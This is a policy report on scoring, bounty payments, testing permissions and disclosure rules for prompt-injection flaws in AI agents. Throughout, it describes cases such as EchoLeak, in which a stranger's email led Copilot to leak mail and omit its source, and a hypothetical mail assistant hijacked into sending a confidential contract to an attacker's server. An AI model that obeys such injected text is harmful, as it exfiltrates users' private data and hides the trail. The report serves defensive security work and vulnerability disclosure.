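Microsoft's "changed" scope rating seems more convincing than NVD's "unchanged", because the stolen information could come from mail and files, and it left through the employee's browser and a Teams service. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) gives NVD's rating some support. It attributes the flaw to poor isolation between trust boundaries inside Copilot, which could be read as a failure within one product. On integrity, NVD probably relied on the public description, which mentions only disclosure. Microsoft may have counted the attacker's control over Copilot's answer, including the instruction not to cite the email.

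Such disagreement is common. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025), Microsoft's settings matched NVD's in 263 of 320 comparisons (82.2%). For EchoLeak, they matched on six of eight metrics.

Microsoft also set three metrics that can change over time, recording that exploit code was unproven, an official fix existed and the report was confirmed. These lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1. According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), another Copilot leak received the same settings and score. The scores don't show whether the two attacks were equally reliable or exposed similar amounts of data.

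### What CVSS leaves out

An attack that works 5% of the time can have the same CVSS score as one that works 95% of the time, because the attack complexity metric has only two values, low and high, and neither measures success rate. A programme that wants to distinguish the two attacks has to look at how often each succeeded in the researcher's trials.

Severity depends just as much on the agent's permissions. The same malicious email might expose one folder at a company that limits its assistant's access, and every contract at a company that doesn't. CVSS lets each customer adjust a score for its own systems, but a bounty programme normally needs one rating for the product.

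Users can also change a flaw's severity by connecting another tool. The attack through ChatGPT's shared package service could steal email only if the victim had connected Gmail. If a user later gave the mail assistant access to a payment service, the same flaw might let an injection threaten their money as well as their privacy.

Other public ratings supply some of the missing information. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded that an attacker could automate EchoLeak, which matters because sending another email costs almost nothing. A separate statistical forecast was less useful because on 16 November 2026 it put the chance of EchoLeak being exploited within 30 days at 7.2%, 18 months after Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers.

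### OWASP's scoring proposal for agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which starts with a CVSS version 4 score and adds points for what the agent can do. It uses ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column shows one reasonable way to score the mail assistant, assuming it fetches addresses without asking and remembers things only within a session.

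| Factor | What earns a full point | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting in real or critical systems without approval | 1 |
| Tools | Broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Language | Ordinary language directly drives tool calls | 1 |
| Context | Broad information about its surroundings drives decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Highly variable behaviour with weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
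| Persistence | Memory lasts between sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | It can take on other roles or cross between customers | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | It can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0 |

The factors add up to 5. The calculation is then:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total / 10) × threat multiplier

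AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a proof of concept exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP treats a proof of concept almost like a real attack because anyone can copy an injection written in ordinary language. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

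If the mail assistant's leak had a CVSS score of 7.0, the uplift would be 3 × 0.5 × 0.97 ≈ 1.5 and the final score would be 8.5. Strong mitigations would reduce that score to 5.7.

This handles permissions and tools better than CVSS does, but the factors mostly describe the agent rather than the flaw. If an agent gets a full point on every factor, any flaw with a proof of concept and weak mitigations scores 9.7 or higher, even one that CVSS rates at 0.1. OWASP accepts that a minor technical flaw can score high this way, and recommends restricting the agent instead of focusing on the patch. That is good advice if the flaw gives an attacker some control over the agent's abilities, but it makes little sense otherwise.

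The mitigation factor also has a large effect. If the mail assistant asked for approval before every fetch, its autonomy score would fall to 0, but that alone would lower the final score only from 8.5 to 8.2. If the assessor also counted the approval step as a strong mitigation, the final score would be 5.5. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether to count it that way, and their ratings would then differ by a severity band.

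AIVSS has no place for a measured success rate either. Unpredictable behaviour *raises* the score, even when it makes a particular attack less reliable.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is still unfinished. In November 2025, AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* described it as a draft and said version 1.0 was expected the following year. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* still cited that version in June. OWASP calls the 0.67 floor provisional and wants data from real deployments to calibrate it. It also warns against averaging scores or ranking flaws within a band by decimal differences.

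### What the programmes offer

Reward tables use broader categories than either scoring system.

| Programme and date | Flaws relevant to agents | Maximum before bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI VRP, October 2025 | Rogue actions in flagship products | $20,000 |
| | Sensitive data exfiltration in flagship products | $15,000 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot event, February–March 2026 | Inference manipulation, which includes prompt injection | $8,000 |
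| | Command injection or improper access control | $20,000 |
| OpenAI Safety, March 2026 | Third-party prompt injection and other agent risks | $7,500 |
| OpenAI Security, November 2026 | Critical flaws in core products | $30,000 |
| | Exceptional critical flaws | $100,000 |
| Mozilla's 0DIN, August 2026 | Tool-call abuse and multi-step injection chains | $5,000 |
| | Remote code execution and leaks between customers | $15,000 |

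**Google** pays according to the outcome and the product. Its flagship tier covers AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace products. The standard tier, which includes AI Studio and the coding agent Jules, has a lower maximum for rogue actions, at $15,000. For data exfiltration, the maximum is $15,000 in both of these tiers and $10,000 in the lowest tier, SecurityWeek reports. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* gives a maximum of $5,000 for lesser categories such as phishing enablement.

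The $30,000 in that headline includes bonuses. VPNHub's *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* quotes Google's explanation that multipliers for report quality and novelty can raise a $20,000 base reward to $30,000, which implies a maximum combined multiplier of 1.5.

Microsoft paid between $250 and $30,000 at its event, depending on the type of flaw, its severity and the quality of the report. A Critical prompt injection earned $8,000 with a high-quality report and $2,000 with a low-quality one. An Important one earned $4,000 and $1,250, respectively.

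A flaw's type could matter more to the reward than its severity. Microsoft's public record for EchoLeak has "Information Disclosure" in its title but describes the flaw as "Ai command injection". At the event, Microsoft offered up to $8,000 for information disclosure and $20,000 for command injection. Because Microsoft paid the single highest award a report qualified for, a flaw like EchoLeak could receive the command injection award, but only if Microsoft agreed that persuading a model counts as conventional command injection. The award table's separate row for inference manipulation suggests that it might not.

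OpenAI raised the top reward in its Security programme from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). On 2 November 2026 it raised the reward ranges for less exceptional flaws and added bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains how OpenAI calculates its largest example payment, $171,925. OpenAI multiplies the $100,000 reward for an exceptional flaw by 1.30 because the feature is new and by 1.15 because the report is good. A bonus for the highest loyalty tier makes up the rest, which implies another multiplier of 1.15.

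Most researchers can't expect all three. With only the quality bonus, a critical flaw that earned the full $30,000 base would pay $34,500.

The November increase does not seem to have changed the Safety programme. Neither Help Net Security nor Punto Informatico mentions a higher Safety maximum, so the $7,500 from March remains the latest published figure. SecurityWeek reported that this amount was for high-severity, consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear recommendations for fixing them.

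**0DIN** has four reward levels, according to CyberSecTools' *0DIN AI Bug Bounty*: $500, $2,500, $5,000 and $15,000. It puts system prompt extraction in the second level, although Microsoft doesn't consider that a vulnerability. The difference makes commercial sense because 0DIN sells security teams tests and intelligence based on validated findings, so a report can be valuable to it even if the model's developer would never patch the problem.

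### Pricing the mail assistant's leak

Suppose the mail assistant is a main product of whichever company receives the report. When the user asks only for a summary, a stranger's email makes the assistant send a confidential contract to the stranger's server in eight trials out of ten. The report is excellent, and nobody has reported the flaw before. The amounts below are plausible maximums, since every company keeps some discretion.

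| Programme | Likely category | Reward | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Sensitive data exfiltration | Up to $15,000, or $22,500 with full bonuses | $10,000 before bonuses in the lowest product tier |
| Microsoft event | Inference manipulation, Critical | $8,000 | $4,000 if asking for a summary counts as interaction; $20,000 if the leak counts as command injection |
| OpenAI Safety | Third-party prompt injection | Up to $7,500 | Probably nothing if it works less than half the time |
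| OpenAI Security | Critical flaw | Up to $30,000, or $34,500 with the quality bonus | Less if OpenAI rates it below critical |
| 0DIN | Tool-call abuse | $5,000 | $15,000 if it counts as a leak between customers |

Google's category is the safest guess, because one of its examples is an injection that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Microsoft's rating is less certain, but Microsoft scored EchoLeak as needing no user interaction even though the employee had to ask a question, which is about what the mail assistant's user does.

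The two OpenAI rows describe the same email and the same stolen contract, but the Security programme's base maximum is four times as high. OpenAI can move a report from one programme to the other, so the researcher doesn't control which programme handles it.

The researcher can still influence which programme takes the report by finding out which check failed. If the fetch tool was supposed to block unknown addresses and an unusual web address got past the filter, the report describes an ordinary coding flaw as well as a prompt injection. It then has a much stronger case for the Security programme. This helps engineers, who can fix the filter, but it also encourages researchers to play down the injection that made the filter necessary.

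Google handles this better, with one panel that considers both its abuse and security tables and pays the highest reward that applies. A researcher who picks the wrong label should therefore lose nothing. OpenAI already shares triage between its two programmes, so adopting a similar rule would not be a large change.

### Known payments and the complaint that they are too low

The maximums are a poor guide to what researchers receive. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, reported that the Safety programme's first two rewards averaged $500 and that the Security programme's rewards averaged $590.95 over three months. Two rewards in the first few days are too few to show a pattern, and the Security average includes minor flaws, so payments for serious flaws are more informative.

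In October 2026 the security company Parameter reported that a shared ChatGPT conversation could run an attacker's code in the browser of anyone who opened the link. The attacker could read that person's private chats and act through the account. According to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026), OpenAI raised the report's priority from P2 to P1 and paid $5,000, which the developer Simon Willison thought might be low given the possible damage. The bug was a conventional web flaw in a mathematical keyboard, so it did not belong in the lower-paying Safety programme.

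OpenAI paid Hacktron AI slightly more, $6,500, a few months earlier. Punto Informatico's *Ricercatori hanno usato Claude per colpire OpenAI* describes how Hacktron's researchers broke into OpenAI's discussion forum and used login tokens stored there to get into employees' ChatGPT accounts. The tokens could also have opened internal code repositories, but the researchers stopped and reported the problem. OpenAI restricted the forum's permissions and revoked the tokens within 14 hours. One of the flaws was in software from the forum's supplier, which may have affected the payment.

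OpenAI's November examples support the critics. According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, the reward for taking over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. The higher figure is a base reward of $30,000 with all three bonuses at their maximum, so a typical researcher would get less. The base reward alone is still six times what Parameter received for an attack that also began with one click.

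Parameter may receive more than $5,000. OpenAI promised to pay the difference on any bounty awarded in the 30 days before the announcement if the new ranges were higher. Parameter had submitted its report 15 days before the announcement, so its payment should qualify, but Hacktron's probably came too early.

The gap between severity and payment can be even wider for agent flaws. Anthropic rated Aonan Guan's attack on its code-review tool 9.4 out of 10 for severity but paid $100 for it. The tool was not hardened against prompt injection, which might explain a reduced reward, but a critical rating with such a small payment gives researchers conflicting signals about whether to look for similar flaws.

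Companies have reasons to pay less than the possible damage would suggest. A bounty buys information that helps engineers fix something, and the program has to pay for many reports. OpenAI's new quality bonus reflects the first reason, since a reliable proof of concept isolates the bug and shows when an attacker can use it. In the Safety rules quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, OpenAI says it wants to reward bug fixes and can't pay for general improvements to its products.

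That is a good reason to reject a report that only shows a model following a stranger's instructions. It is a weaker reason for the low maximum Safety reward, because the same rules already require every accepted report to have a clear fix. Prompt injections may be easier to find than flaws in code, so OpenAI might attract enough reports with lower rewards. But reliable attacks that steal private data from a well-defended agent take skill and many trials, and someone who can find them could spend that time on the Security programme instead.

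## Permission to test, disclosure and public records

A researcher who sends an AI mail assistant fifty malicious emails is experimenting on other people's computers. Without permission, the experiment can look like an attack. A bounty programme's rules give that permission only for systems the company controls, but an agent also constantly uses services run by others.

### Test accounts

In its general bounty rules as of February 2025, Google told researchers to target only their own accounts and never try to access anyone else's data. It also advised them to create an account just for testing, because it couldn't guarantee that it would restore an account it disabled during the tests. A researcher who loses an account halfway through a batch of trials could also lose the conversations that prove what happened in the earlier trials.

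Even in a test with two accounts, an agent can easily reach beyond them. If the victim account has a shared folder, the file search may return a colleague's documents. If it has real contacts, a hijacked assistant could email them. The victim account should therefore contain only invented data and have only the tools the test needs connected.

Testers need similar care in choosing where to put the attacker's text. Any agent can read a public web page or an issue in a public repository, so a test injection there may hijack a stranger's agent. Emailing the text to a single inbox or putting it in a private repository avoids this.

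In Pandex's llms.txt experiment, other companies' agents installed its harmless packages. The results were more convincing than those of a laboratory test, and holding the package names kept criminals from claiming them. But the companies whose machines ran the code had not volunteered, and a programme with Google's rule would not have covered the test. Pandex's direct tests of models showed the same weakness without involving bystanders.

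Google asks researchers to report a potential flaw as soon as they discover it, and its panel considers the maximum impact when it sets the reward. Estimating an attack's success rate reliably still takes many trials, but researchers can run them between two test accounts without exposing anyone. Using a stolen login to see what else it opens puts other people's data at risk, so Hacktron's researchers were right to stop before they tried OpenAI employees' tokens on internal code repositories.

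When a researcher reaches a real person's data, the company may also have to decide whether the access was a breach that it must legally report. HackerOne considers some privacy laws unclear on this point, and suggests that a clear statement authorising good-faith research may help a company distinguish such research from a reportable breach.

### When the mail provider has not agreed

In a hypothetical case, the mail assistant's maker invites reports of prompt injection and permits tests on its product. An independent provider stores all the mail, and the assistant connects to it through an MCP server. The provider's terms forbid customers from sending malicious content or testing its security. The researcher owns both mailboxes.

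Testers who own the mailboxes are still bound by the provider's conditions, because the provider owns the servers. The assistant's maker can't waive another company's terms. OpenAI's Safety programme rules of March 2026 require any testing for MCP risks to comply with third parties' terms. Google can't authorise tests of Google-branded sites that its partners run, and its bounty doesn't authorise tests of applications that customers host on Google Cloud.

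The researcher could still get most of the evidence in one of these ways:

- ask the provider for written permission, giving the accounts and the number of messages
- run a small mail server on their own domain and connect the assistant to that
- write a substitute MCP server that returns the malicious email as if it came from an inbox
- ask the assistant's maker to run the last step under its own agreement with the provider

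The substitute server is probably the easiest option. A researcher can use it to show that the assistant sends the contract to the attacker after a mail tool returns this text. The test doesn't establish that the provider would deliver the email, since a spam filter might catch it. The substitute may also format messages differently from the real server, which could change the success rate.

The report should explain why the researcher used a substitute. Otherwise, staff may think the victim has to install a malicious server, a different attack that the programme might not accept.

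### What a safe harbour promises

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who keep to stated rules. Longpre and Appel (2025) explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that researchers want one because a company's ordinary terms may ban reverse engineering or automated data collection, and a broad reading of those bans covers a lot of useful testing.

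HackerOne offers two standard versions that companies on its platform can adopt. The Gold Standard Safe Harbor, introduced in 2022, covers research on conventional systems such as web applications. On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) added the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts the AI version agrees to:

- treat good-faith AI research as authorised
- refrain from legal action over it
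- exempt researchers from some restrictive terms of service
- support researchers if a third party pursues a claim over authorised research

HackerOne gives new programmes its Gold Standard safe harbour by default, but each company has to choose the AI version. An agent test may need both, because checking whether the fetch tool enforces its address list tests ordinary software, while trying thirty wordings of the same email tests a model's behaviour. HackerOne shows a badge for each safe harbour on the programme's page, so researchers can easily check which ones apply before starting.

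Under HackerOne's guidance, a company should not decide on its own whether research was in good faith, and it can't withdraw the protection afterwards. These limits matter because a dispute is most likely to start after the company reads a report it doesn't like.

Adopting a safe harbour doesn't change a programme's scope. A company can promise not to sue someone for testing a jailbreak and still pay nothing for the result.

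The AI safe harbour covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Under it, the assistant's maker would promise to support the researcher if the mail provider objected to the test emails, but only if the research was authorised. A test that broke the provider's terms might not qualify, especially under a rule like OpenAI's. The provider could also close the mailboxes whatever the assistant's maker said.

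When a report to GitHub reveals a problem in another company's product, GitHub passes on the substance only after it has notified the researcher and the other company has promised not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with written permission. Agent makers would do well to copy this policy, because many of their reports will involve a connected service.

No company can promise what a prosecutor will do. CyberScoop reports that the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy did not amend the law, and it doesn't stop companies from suing or bind state prosecutors or other countries.

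The preamble to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act acknowledges that security researchers could face criminal and civil liability in some member states. It encourages governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting them, but doesn't itself give them immunity. A company's written permission still helps, because computer-misuse laws usually depend on whether access was authorised. However, a company can authorise access only to its own systems.

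### When an agent flaw gets a CVE

Whether a confirmed flaw gets a CVE identifier can depend more on where the software runs than on how much harm the flaw could do. Under its policy of 20 November 2025, OpenAI generally assigns CVE identifiers to important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes, and generally doesn't assign them to flaws on its own servers. It also excludes jailbreaks, misconfigurations and fixes that only add another layer of defence.

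A flaw in a copy of Codex on a developer's laptop could therefore get a CVE. The ChatGPT flaw that let an attacker collect another user's email through a shared package service would not normally get one, because OpenAI hosted the service.

Vulnerability notices were originally used to tell people what to update. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) describes how cloud companies used to say nothing about a flaw unless customers had to act. In June 2024 Microsoft announced that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to do. It cited a new CVE programme rule that organisations assigning identifiers should publish a flaw if either it could cause significant harm or others need to act on it or assess the risk.

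Because the criteria are joined by "or", serious harm alone is enough. OpenAI's general exclusion of server-side flaws is hard to reconcile with that aim, although the word "should" leaves OpenAI some discretion.

Microsoft has applied its policy to agents. EchoLeak got a CVE after Microsoft had fixed it, and so did at least two more leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026. CIRCL's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists the January case, CVE-2026-24307, with the tag "Exclusively Hosted Service", which Microsoft uses for flaws that require no action from customers.

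The CVE programme is still working out how its rules apply to prompt injection. Minutes of the CVE Board describe a draft playbook from its AI working group on when flaws in AI systems should get identifiers. The group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications that use models, not in the models. This makes sense for the mail assistant. "Version 2.3 of this assistant sends private files to unapproved addresses" identifies a product and a problem that its maker can fix, whereas "The model follows instructions in emails" could describe almost any assistant and might never be fixed.

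### What a silent fix costs

A CVE record can leave out important details of an attack. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, is the record for SearchLeak, the attack that Varonis built from three vulnerabilities. It describes the flaw in one sentence, as a command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft adds that it has fully mitigated the flaw and that users don't need to act. The record doesn't explain how an attack reaches its victim or how long Copilot was vulnerable.

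Even from a record this short, a customer can learn that there was a leak and what name to search for. If the company fixes the flaw silently, the customer may never think to check for earlier thefts, which the fix can't undo. A customer who knew about the leak could look for suspicious emails, change any passwords in the exposed files and warn clients.

Customers' own logs may not help if the data left from the vendor's servers, as in ShadowLeak. The vendor may then be the only party able to tell customers whether they were affected.

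Without disclosure, it is also harder for customers to decide what an agent should be allowed to do. A law firm might stop connecting client files to an assistant if it knew that the assistant had leaked private data three times in a year. Disclosure warns other developers too. Those who read about the DNS leaks from ChatGPT or Agentforce, for example, can check whether their own products leak data the same way.

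Public databases also become misleading. Someone who counts CVEs might conclude that Copilot leaks data more often than ChatGPT, when the difference could come entirely from Microsoft's and OpenAI's publication policies.

One objection is that security teams already receive more alerts than they can read. Microsoft accepts that some customers don't want to spend time on flaws that require no action from them, so it added a filter to its security guide. This seems better than leaving the flaws out.

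A stronger objection to disclosure is that publishing the exact email used in a prompt injection could help attackers, because the attack may still work occasionally if the company fixed the flaw by retraining the model. That is a reason to withhold the email, but not to withhold the fact that the assistant leaked files.

### When to publish

OpenAI asks researchers to keep the details private while it works on a fix, and it also treats the report as confidential. Once it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, it works out a disclosure timeline with the researcher. Its CVE policy sets no deadline for the fix, so a researcher should ask early for an expected date.

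Google also expects researchers to give it time to fix a flaw before they publish, and only pays a reward if they do. For the calendar attacks on Gemini, it asked for 90 days. It doesn't try to control what researchers publish afterwards, a policy it summarises as "we buy bugs, not silence", but it often comments on their drafts. Google has confirmed that the same approach applies to generative AI.

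A disclosure deadline is harder to apply when a fix only makes an attack less likely to succeed. The company can reasonably say it needs more time, but it could say the same for years. A fair compromise would be to publish the affected product's name, the mechanism and the dates on schedule, but hold back the working attack text until the company has tested its fix against new wordings.

Google's *Expanding Transparency* goes further and makes publication automatic for some reports. A report has to meet all of these conditions:

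- The researcher submitted it on or after 1 December 2026.
- The Google & Alphabet Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) paid at least $10,000 for it.
- At least 30 days have passed since the fix, and at least seven since Google issued the reward and notified the researcher.
- It was not part of a special event or grant, which might involve unreleased products.

Researchers can stay anonymous and propose edits before publication. Google expects to publish the first reports in early 2027.

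It isn't clear whether this includes reports about AI agents. In the announcement, Google refers only to the Google & Alphabet VRP, while SecurityWeek describes the AI VRP as a new programme. Google's general rules from February 2025 also list the abuse programme, which used to handle AI reports, as separate, with its own rules. On a strict reading, AI VRP reports are not included. But Google doesn't explicitly exclude them, so a researcher with a preference should ask before submitting.

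Even if AI reports are included, the $10,000 threshold will leave out many of them, and the public would learn little about ordinary reports. The mail assistant's leak could qualify, because Google pays up to $15,000 for data exfiltration in its main products. Guan's attack on the Gemini CLI Action would not qualify, because it earned $1,337.

### Flaws that several companies share

Google counts the 30 days from its own fix. If the same injection also works on two other companies' agents, Google could publish the report while those agents are still vulnerable. Its published conditions contain no exception for shared flaws. The researcher should tell Google about the other products at the start and, if necessary, propose removing the working injection text from the published report.

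AI models often share flaws. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, one participant's fake control panel worked on nine models. Longpre and Appel call flaws like this "transferable". They argue that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, and that others tell only one of the affected developers.

Their post summarises a 2025 proposal by 34 authors, who want developers to offer safe harbours and bounties for a broad range of AI flaws. They also propose a Disclosure Coordination Center and a standard report form, which would record the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policies it violates. For flaws in a model's output, the researcher would also give statistics on how often the flaw appeared, similar to the trial records that a prompt injection report needs.

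The centre would send each report to everyone who might have to act on it, including model developers, application makers and the sites that host models. For sensitive flaws, it would also set a publication date and deal with requests for more time.

According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), in April 2025 the team was building a prototype website for reports and discussing a pilot of the centre with possible partners. The proposal has already had some influence on legal protection, since HackerOne lists the paper among the recommendations that its AI safe harbour aligns with.

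A coordination centre would help with the mail assistant's leak if the same email worked on several assistants. The researcher may not know which products use the same model, and a company might take a report more seriously if it came from a known organisation. But the centre would also hold working attacks on many products, making it an attractive target. One slow company could delay publication for everyone, unless the centre set a deadline.

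The broad range of flaws is another difficulty, because the authors want bounties to cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. If the centre had to handle every hallucination, staff could take much longer to reach a report of stolen email. It would be more manageable to start with attacks that have a victim and work on more than one product.

For now, researchers often have to contact each affected company themselves. Google objects to private disclosure to third parties for purposes other than fixing the bug, which appears to allow telling another affected vendor. OpenAI asks researchers not to share details while it works on a fix. The simplest approach is to test each product under its own programme's rules and report to all the companies on the same day, telling each that others are affected. That way, no company learns of the flaw long before the others, and the researcher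 can suggest the same publication date to all.

### Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products. Most of its obligations take effect on 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer that becomes aware of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available.

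A bounty report doesn't normally trigger the 24-hour deadline for sending a warning under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, says a vulnerability is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. The Act's preamble adds that flaws found through good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory notification. If the researcher steals only their own invented contract, the mail assistant's maker doesn't have to send a warning. If the maker then checks its logs and finds that a criminal had already used the same trick on a customer, the deadline may apply.

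Manufacturers must also report severe incidents, and the preamble's example is an attacker who gets malicious code into the channel that delivers security updates. The attack on Cline, in which somebody used stolen keys to publish a modified version, was very similar. A manufacturer covered by the Act would probably have to report such an attack if it happened today.

The Act doesn't cover all agent software. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains the Commission's guidance of 27 July, which is not legally binding. The table shows how the guidance applies to some typical products.

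| Product | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Assistant that people use only through a website | Usually outside |
| Commercial agent that people install | Inside, including remote processing by or for its maker that a function depends on |
| Open-source MCP server that somebody sells | Inside, with the seller as manufacturer |
| Free open-source MCP server from an individual who doesn't profit from it | Outside |
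| Free version of open-source software from a company that also sells a paid version | The company has the lighter duties of an open-source "steward", with reporting from 11 December 2027 |

The theft of the same contract could therefore trigger a report if the victim had installed the assistant, but not if they used it in a browser. A leak of personal data from an online service may still have to be reported under data-protection law.

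The Act's treatment of prompt injection is also uncertain. In a passage on high-risk AI systems, the preamble gives data poisoning and adversarial attacks as examples of "AI specific vulnerabilities". This suggests that a flaw doesn't have to be a coding error to count as a vulnerability, and a missing check on where the mail assistant sends files should count even more clearly. But manufacturers could still dispute whether an injection that exploits only the model's tendency to follow instructions counts.

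The requirement for reliable evidence gives companies an incentive to keep poor records. A company that records what its agent read and where it sent data can discover attacks it might otherwise miss, and it then has to report them.

These notifications are not public. They go to a national incident response team and, in most cases, to ENISA at the same time. The national team normally shares them with its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, but it can delay this in exceptional cases, such as when a researcher and a manufacturer are still coordinating disclosure. After the flaw is fixed, ENISA adds it to the European vulnerability database with the manufacturer's agreement.

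The database will do little to fill the gap that OpenAI's CVE policy leaves, because mandatory reports mainly concern installed products, and OpenAI already assigns CVEs to important flaws in software it distributes. Voluntary reports may help more, because ENISA plans to open the reporting platform in a later phase to anyone who wants to submit a vulnerability, including researchers who have found a flaw that nobody has exploited.

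## What the programmes have found, and what the flood of reports has changed

Most bounty reports never become public, so outsiders have to judge the programmes largely by the totals companies choose to release. Those totals show that researchers are finding real flaws in AI products, but the totals are hard to compare.

### Google's totals

In the year from October 2023, its first, Google's AI bounty drew over 140 reports and paid more than $50,000. By October 2025, Google's AI rewards had passed $430,000 in total.

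Much of that increase may have come from one event. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only live hacking event on AI in Tokyo in April 2025, which drew more than 70 reports and paid more than $400,000.

These totals probably overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. "Over $430,000" is also an odd description of the two-year total, since the first year and the Tokyo event alone come to at least $450,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* (2026) gives more than $890,000 in AI rewards for 2025. According to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* (2026), $350,000 of this came from the dedicated AI programme that opened in October. The rest of Google's AI rewards that year came to about half a million dollars, more than the announced total for the previous two years.

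Google may have decided some rewards months after the reports came in, or counted event payments differently. The safest figure for 2025 is $890,000, which presumably includes the Tokyo payments. That is about 5% of the $17.1 million Google paid for all kinds of flaws that year.

Google's other live events in 2025 provide context for Tokyo. The averages below are total rewards divided by all reports, including any that earned nothing.

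| | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bounty, first year | Over 140 | Over $50,000 | About $360 |
| Tokyo, AI | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |
| Sunnyvale, cloud | 130 | $1,600,000 | About $12,300 |
| Las Vegas | 77 | $380,000 | About $4,900 |
| Mexico City, mixed targets including AI | 107 | $566,000 | About $5,300 |

Google paid about 16 times as much per report at the Tokyo event as in the first year of its AI bounty. The difference is weak evidence that Gemini had become less secure, because Google chose who came to Tokyo, whereas anyone could report to the bounty, and many researchers were finding jailbreaks and other problems that Google had already excluded from it.

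### OpenAI, Microsoft and HackerOne

By late March 2026, OpenAI's Security programme had rewarded reports of 417 flaws since it opened in 2023, according to Quinn. The total isn't broken down into agent flaws and ordinary web bugs, and the Safety programme was only a few days old. Microsoft's CVE records for Copilot do identify individual leaks, but the company promised such records only for critical flaws in its cloud services.

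HackerOne's figures cover more of the market because they come from many companies' programmes. In October 2025, HackerOne (2025) announced that valid prompt injection reports had risen 540% and valid AI reports of all kinds 210%. The next year's report, HackerOne (2026), gives a 222% rise in valid AI reports over two years.

If both reports counted the same thing, nearly all of the growth happened in the first year, and the second added about 4%. The figures for programmes that accept AI flaws are even harder to reconcile. HackerOne reported 1,121 of them in 2025, up 270% in a year, but Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026) reports that the number had only doubled in two years. Together, these figures would mean that almost half of the programmes had stopped accepting AI flaws since 2025. HackerOne more likely changed its definitions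 or the periods it compared.

The 2026 figures also mix agent flaws with other problems. Reports of system prompt leakage rose 557% and reports of misinformation rose 455%, though some programmes accept neither. Twice as many programmes accepted AI reports, so the number of valid reports per programme rose by only about 60%.

### What the totals leave out

A company's total rewards can rise because its product got worse, because it raised its bounties or because it invited better researchers. The totals also omit most of what happened to rejected reports. In Google's first year, five out of six AI reports led to no mitigation. Some were jailbreaks and some were probably mistakes, but others may have been real attacks that staff couldn't reproduce. A breakdown of these reports by reason for rejection would show whether the programme was filtering out noise or discarding evidence of real attacks.

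The number of flaws that remain is unknown, but a company could estimate it with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose its own testers find *a* flaws, outside researchers independently find *b*, and *m* flaws appear on both lists. The estimated total is:

N ≈ (a × b) / m

If the company finds 40 flaws and outsiders find 30, with 10 found by both, the estimated total is 120. The two groups have found 60 different flaws between them, so about 60 remain. If both had found 25 of the same flaws, the estimated total would be 48, with only three left to find.

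The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the groups search independently. In practice both groups find the easy flaws first, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate is even lower when the groups use similar AI tools. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, which could mean that few flaws are left or that many people are running the same models on the same targets.

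The most direct way to tell whether a programme made users safer would be to compare confirmed thefts and harmful actions per million agent tasks before and after it opened, and to check the change against similar products. Companies could also hire testers to attack each new version with the same budget, adapting their attacks as they go, and publish how often the attacks succeed.

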